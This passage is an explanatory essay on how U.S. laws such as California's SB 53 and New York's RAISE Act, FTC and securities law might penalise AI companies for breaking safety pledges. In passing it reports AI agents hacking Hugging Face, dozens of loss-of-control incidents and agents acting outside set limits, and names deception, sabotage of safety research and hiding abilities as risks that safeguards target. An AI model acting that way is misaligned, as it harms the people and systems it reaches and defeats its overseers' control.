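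The reaction did affect OpenAI's conduct. Within days, Altman admitted the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added wording to the contract that ruled out intentional surveillance of Americans. Critics still questioned whether the new wording had loopholes. But users had won a concession in less than a week, while critics of Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge had won none in nine months.

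Some of the anger was about inconsistency, since Altman had appeared to side with Anthropic before taking the contract, but most of it was probably about the policy. OpenAI had dropped a much clearer promise two years earlier, in January 2024, when it removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its rules. Journalists noticed, but there was no rush to delete the app like the one after the contract, when users had a specific deal to object to and a competitor to move to.

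## Does the law put a price on breaking a public pledge?

The law puts a price on breaking some public pledges, but so far that price has been low. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published safety framework. It is not known to have imposed such a fine. The same law lets companies rewrite their frameworks, so a company can openly withdraw a pledge without being fined.

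Customers may forgive a broken pledge because they want the product, but a judge is supposed to apply the law even if nobody is angry about the breach. The judge needs evidence and a text definite enough to apply, though, and somebody has to bring the case. In California, only the attorney general can enforce the framework law, so a company's risk depends heavily on one elected official's priorities.

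The law can also help audiences hold companies to their pledges by forcing companies to disclose what they do. In the earlier example, an insincere company gains 1 from making a pledge and loses 5 if people notice it break the pledge. If the chance of being noticed is 10 percent, the company expects to gain 0.5 by pledging. Adding a fine of 1 for a breach that people notice lowers the expected gain only to 0.4. But if a disclosure law raised the chance to 30 percent, the company would expect to lose 0.5 even without a fine, so it would do better not to pledge. Disclosure deters the company only if people care that it broke the pledge.

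Several American laws could apply to a broken safety pledge.

| Law | What it punishes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not following a published framework, or making false statements about it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Failing to file required reports, or making false statements | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California's unfair competition law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | $2,500 per violation |
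| Florida's deceptive practices law | Deceptive or unfair business practices | $10,000 per violation |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Deceptive or unfair business practices | Usually no fine at first; over $50,000 for each violation of a later order |
| Federal securities law | Misleading investors | Investors' losses, plus penalties sought by regulators |

### What the states require

SB 53 places its main duties on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation. The framework must describe their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside evaluation and the risks of using models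 internally.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. It has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so an honest mistake could still lead to a fine.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic brought in an average of $1 million in revenue about every 16 minutes. A long breach might count as several violations, but the law doesn't specify how to count them.

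The rule on changes may matter more than the fine. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Hundreds of companies let their climate targets disappear without explanation, but a large AI developer can't legally do that with its framework. Anthropic seems to have complied when it withdrew its pause pledge, because it published the new policy and its reasons. However, a company could apparently loosen its framework, release a model the next day and wait four weeks to disclose the change, although it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments with the model.

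Much of what companies report to the state also stays confidential. They send summaries of the risks of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them. Companies have to report only the most serious incidents. Most reportable categories require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The state said the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

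SB 53 protects employees who assess these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. This could help with promises that depend on a company's own tests, because staff may be the only people who know that a model has crossed a threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records could find breaches that customers and campaigners would miss.

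### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's framework called for safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

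OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

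The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and the accusation has had no known outcome. Any investigation would have to establish what OpenAI had promised before deciding whether it had broken the promise. The researchers who scored companies on their White House commitments had the same difficulty. SB 53 makes a company's framework enforceable but leaves the company to write it, so unclear wording can give the company a defence.

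### When is a safety claim deceptive?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then allowed others to see it. Facebook paid no fine but had to obey an order on how it handled privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

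The FTC may find a safety pledge harder to enforce than a privacy policy, because it would have to show that the pledge was likely to matter to consumers.

In the autumn of 2026, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). Observator News' *Investigaţie deschisă asupra OpenAI de procurorul general al Californiei*, citing Reuters, describes the inquiry as the first formal American enforcement action to examine AI agents that act outside set limits. The inquiry concerns possible dangers to consumers, so any penalty might have little to do with the companies' public pledges.

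California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is closer to a case about broken assurances. Part of it accuses the company of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate controls, a claim the state could make even if OpenAI had never said anything about safety. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A penalty for those statements would resemble an inconsistency cost, although many of them were claims about what OpenAI was already doing rather than promises about the future.

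The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53, and those laws could cost OpenAI more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

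The investigation has already given OpenAI's audiences new information. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office about the 80 or more loss-of-control incidents. The complaint also says the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, so even a legal demand may not reveal everything.

A lawsuit can also name an executive. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026, PPC Land (2026) reports. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of concealing ChatGPT's risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The case is about harm to users, especially children, not about a broken pledge.

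The federal government could weaken some of these state laws. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety legislation, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### What can investors sue over?

Anthropic's public shareholders can sue if the company misleads them. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). But breaking a promise isn't securities fraud by itself. Investors generally have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise or that it misdescribed what it was already doing. The law therefore treats a company that pledged insincerely more harshly than one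 that meant its pledge and later changed its mind.

Investors must also have lost money, usually because the share price fell when they learned the truth. If the price rises when a company drops an expensive pledge, investors have no loss to recover, even if the company lied to them.

Courts often dismiss general assurances as puffery, meaning statements too vague or too obviously promotional for a reasonable investor to rely on. A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to Hewlett-Packard (HP) in 2017. HP had publicised its code of ethics. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had violated its standards, and the share price fell. Shareholders sued, but the court ruled that the code was aspirational, since it set out how staff should behave without claiming that they always did.

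By the same reasoning, a company's statement that it is "committed to safety" would probably not support a lawsuit, but a statement that six outside evaluators can see its internal systems might, because it is either true or false. Anthropic's warnings to investors also protect it, because a shareholder who read in the prospectus that the company might drift from its mission would find it hard to claim later that the company had not disclosed the risk.

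Federal law shields many statements about the future from private lawsuits if the company attaches meaningful warnings, but this protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. A promise in Anthropic's prospectus was therefore legally riskier than the same promise would be in a later report.

### Do penalties make companies promise less?

A company that never sets a limit can't be fined for exceeding it, so penalties for broken promises may discourage companies from making promises. That would be a loss if the promises do some good. A company that makes five serious commitments and breaks one may well be more careful than a company that makes none.

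A penalty large enough to enforce a pledge could also deter companies that intend to keep it from making it. In the earlier example, a company that would gain 8 from training a forbidden model needed a penalty above 8 to hold it back. Now suppose an honest company gains 1 from making a precise pledge, but there is a 20 percent chance that a court will find it in breach despite its efforts, because of a mistake or a dispute over wording. If the penalty is 4, the expected loss is 0.8 and the company makes the pledge. If the penalty is 10, the expected loss is 2 and it makes no pledge.

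In June 2024 a new Canadian law required companies to have proper evidence for their environmental claims, with penalties of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. In response, the Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands companies, removed the content from its website and said the law had created uncertainty. The group might have been withdrawing claims it couldn't support, which was the law's purpose, but it also stopped publishing commitments that people could have held it to.

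The evidence from AI is weaker. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and by July reviewers had found that three other leading companies had weakened theirs too. We would expect these changes if the law made companies more cautious about making promises, but Anthropic blamed competition, which could also explain the other companies' changes. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex shows that vague wording can be useful to a company once its framework is enforceable, but OpenAI wrote that wording before the law took effect, so the case doesn't show that the law caused the vagueness.

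SB 53 limits a company's ability to escape a pledge by taking it down. The Canadian oil companies could remove their claims, but a large AI developer has to keep a framework on its website and justify any material change to it. Critics can then compare the old and new versions, as they did with Anthropic's.

The law does much less to prevent vagueness. A company has to describe how it approaches dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't have to include a numerical limit or promise to pause. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summarised the requirement in Nolan's article as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Legislators could instead set minimum limits that companies would have to meet whether or not they had promised anything.
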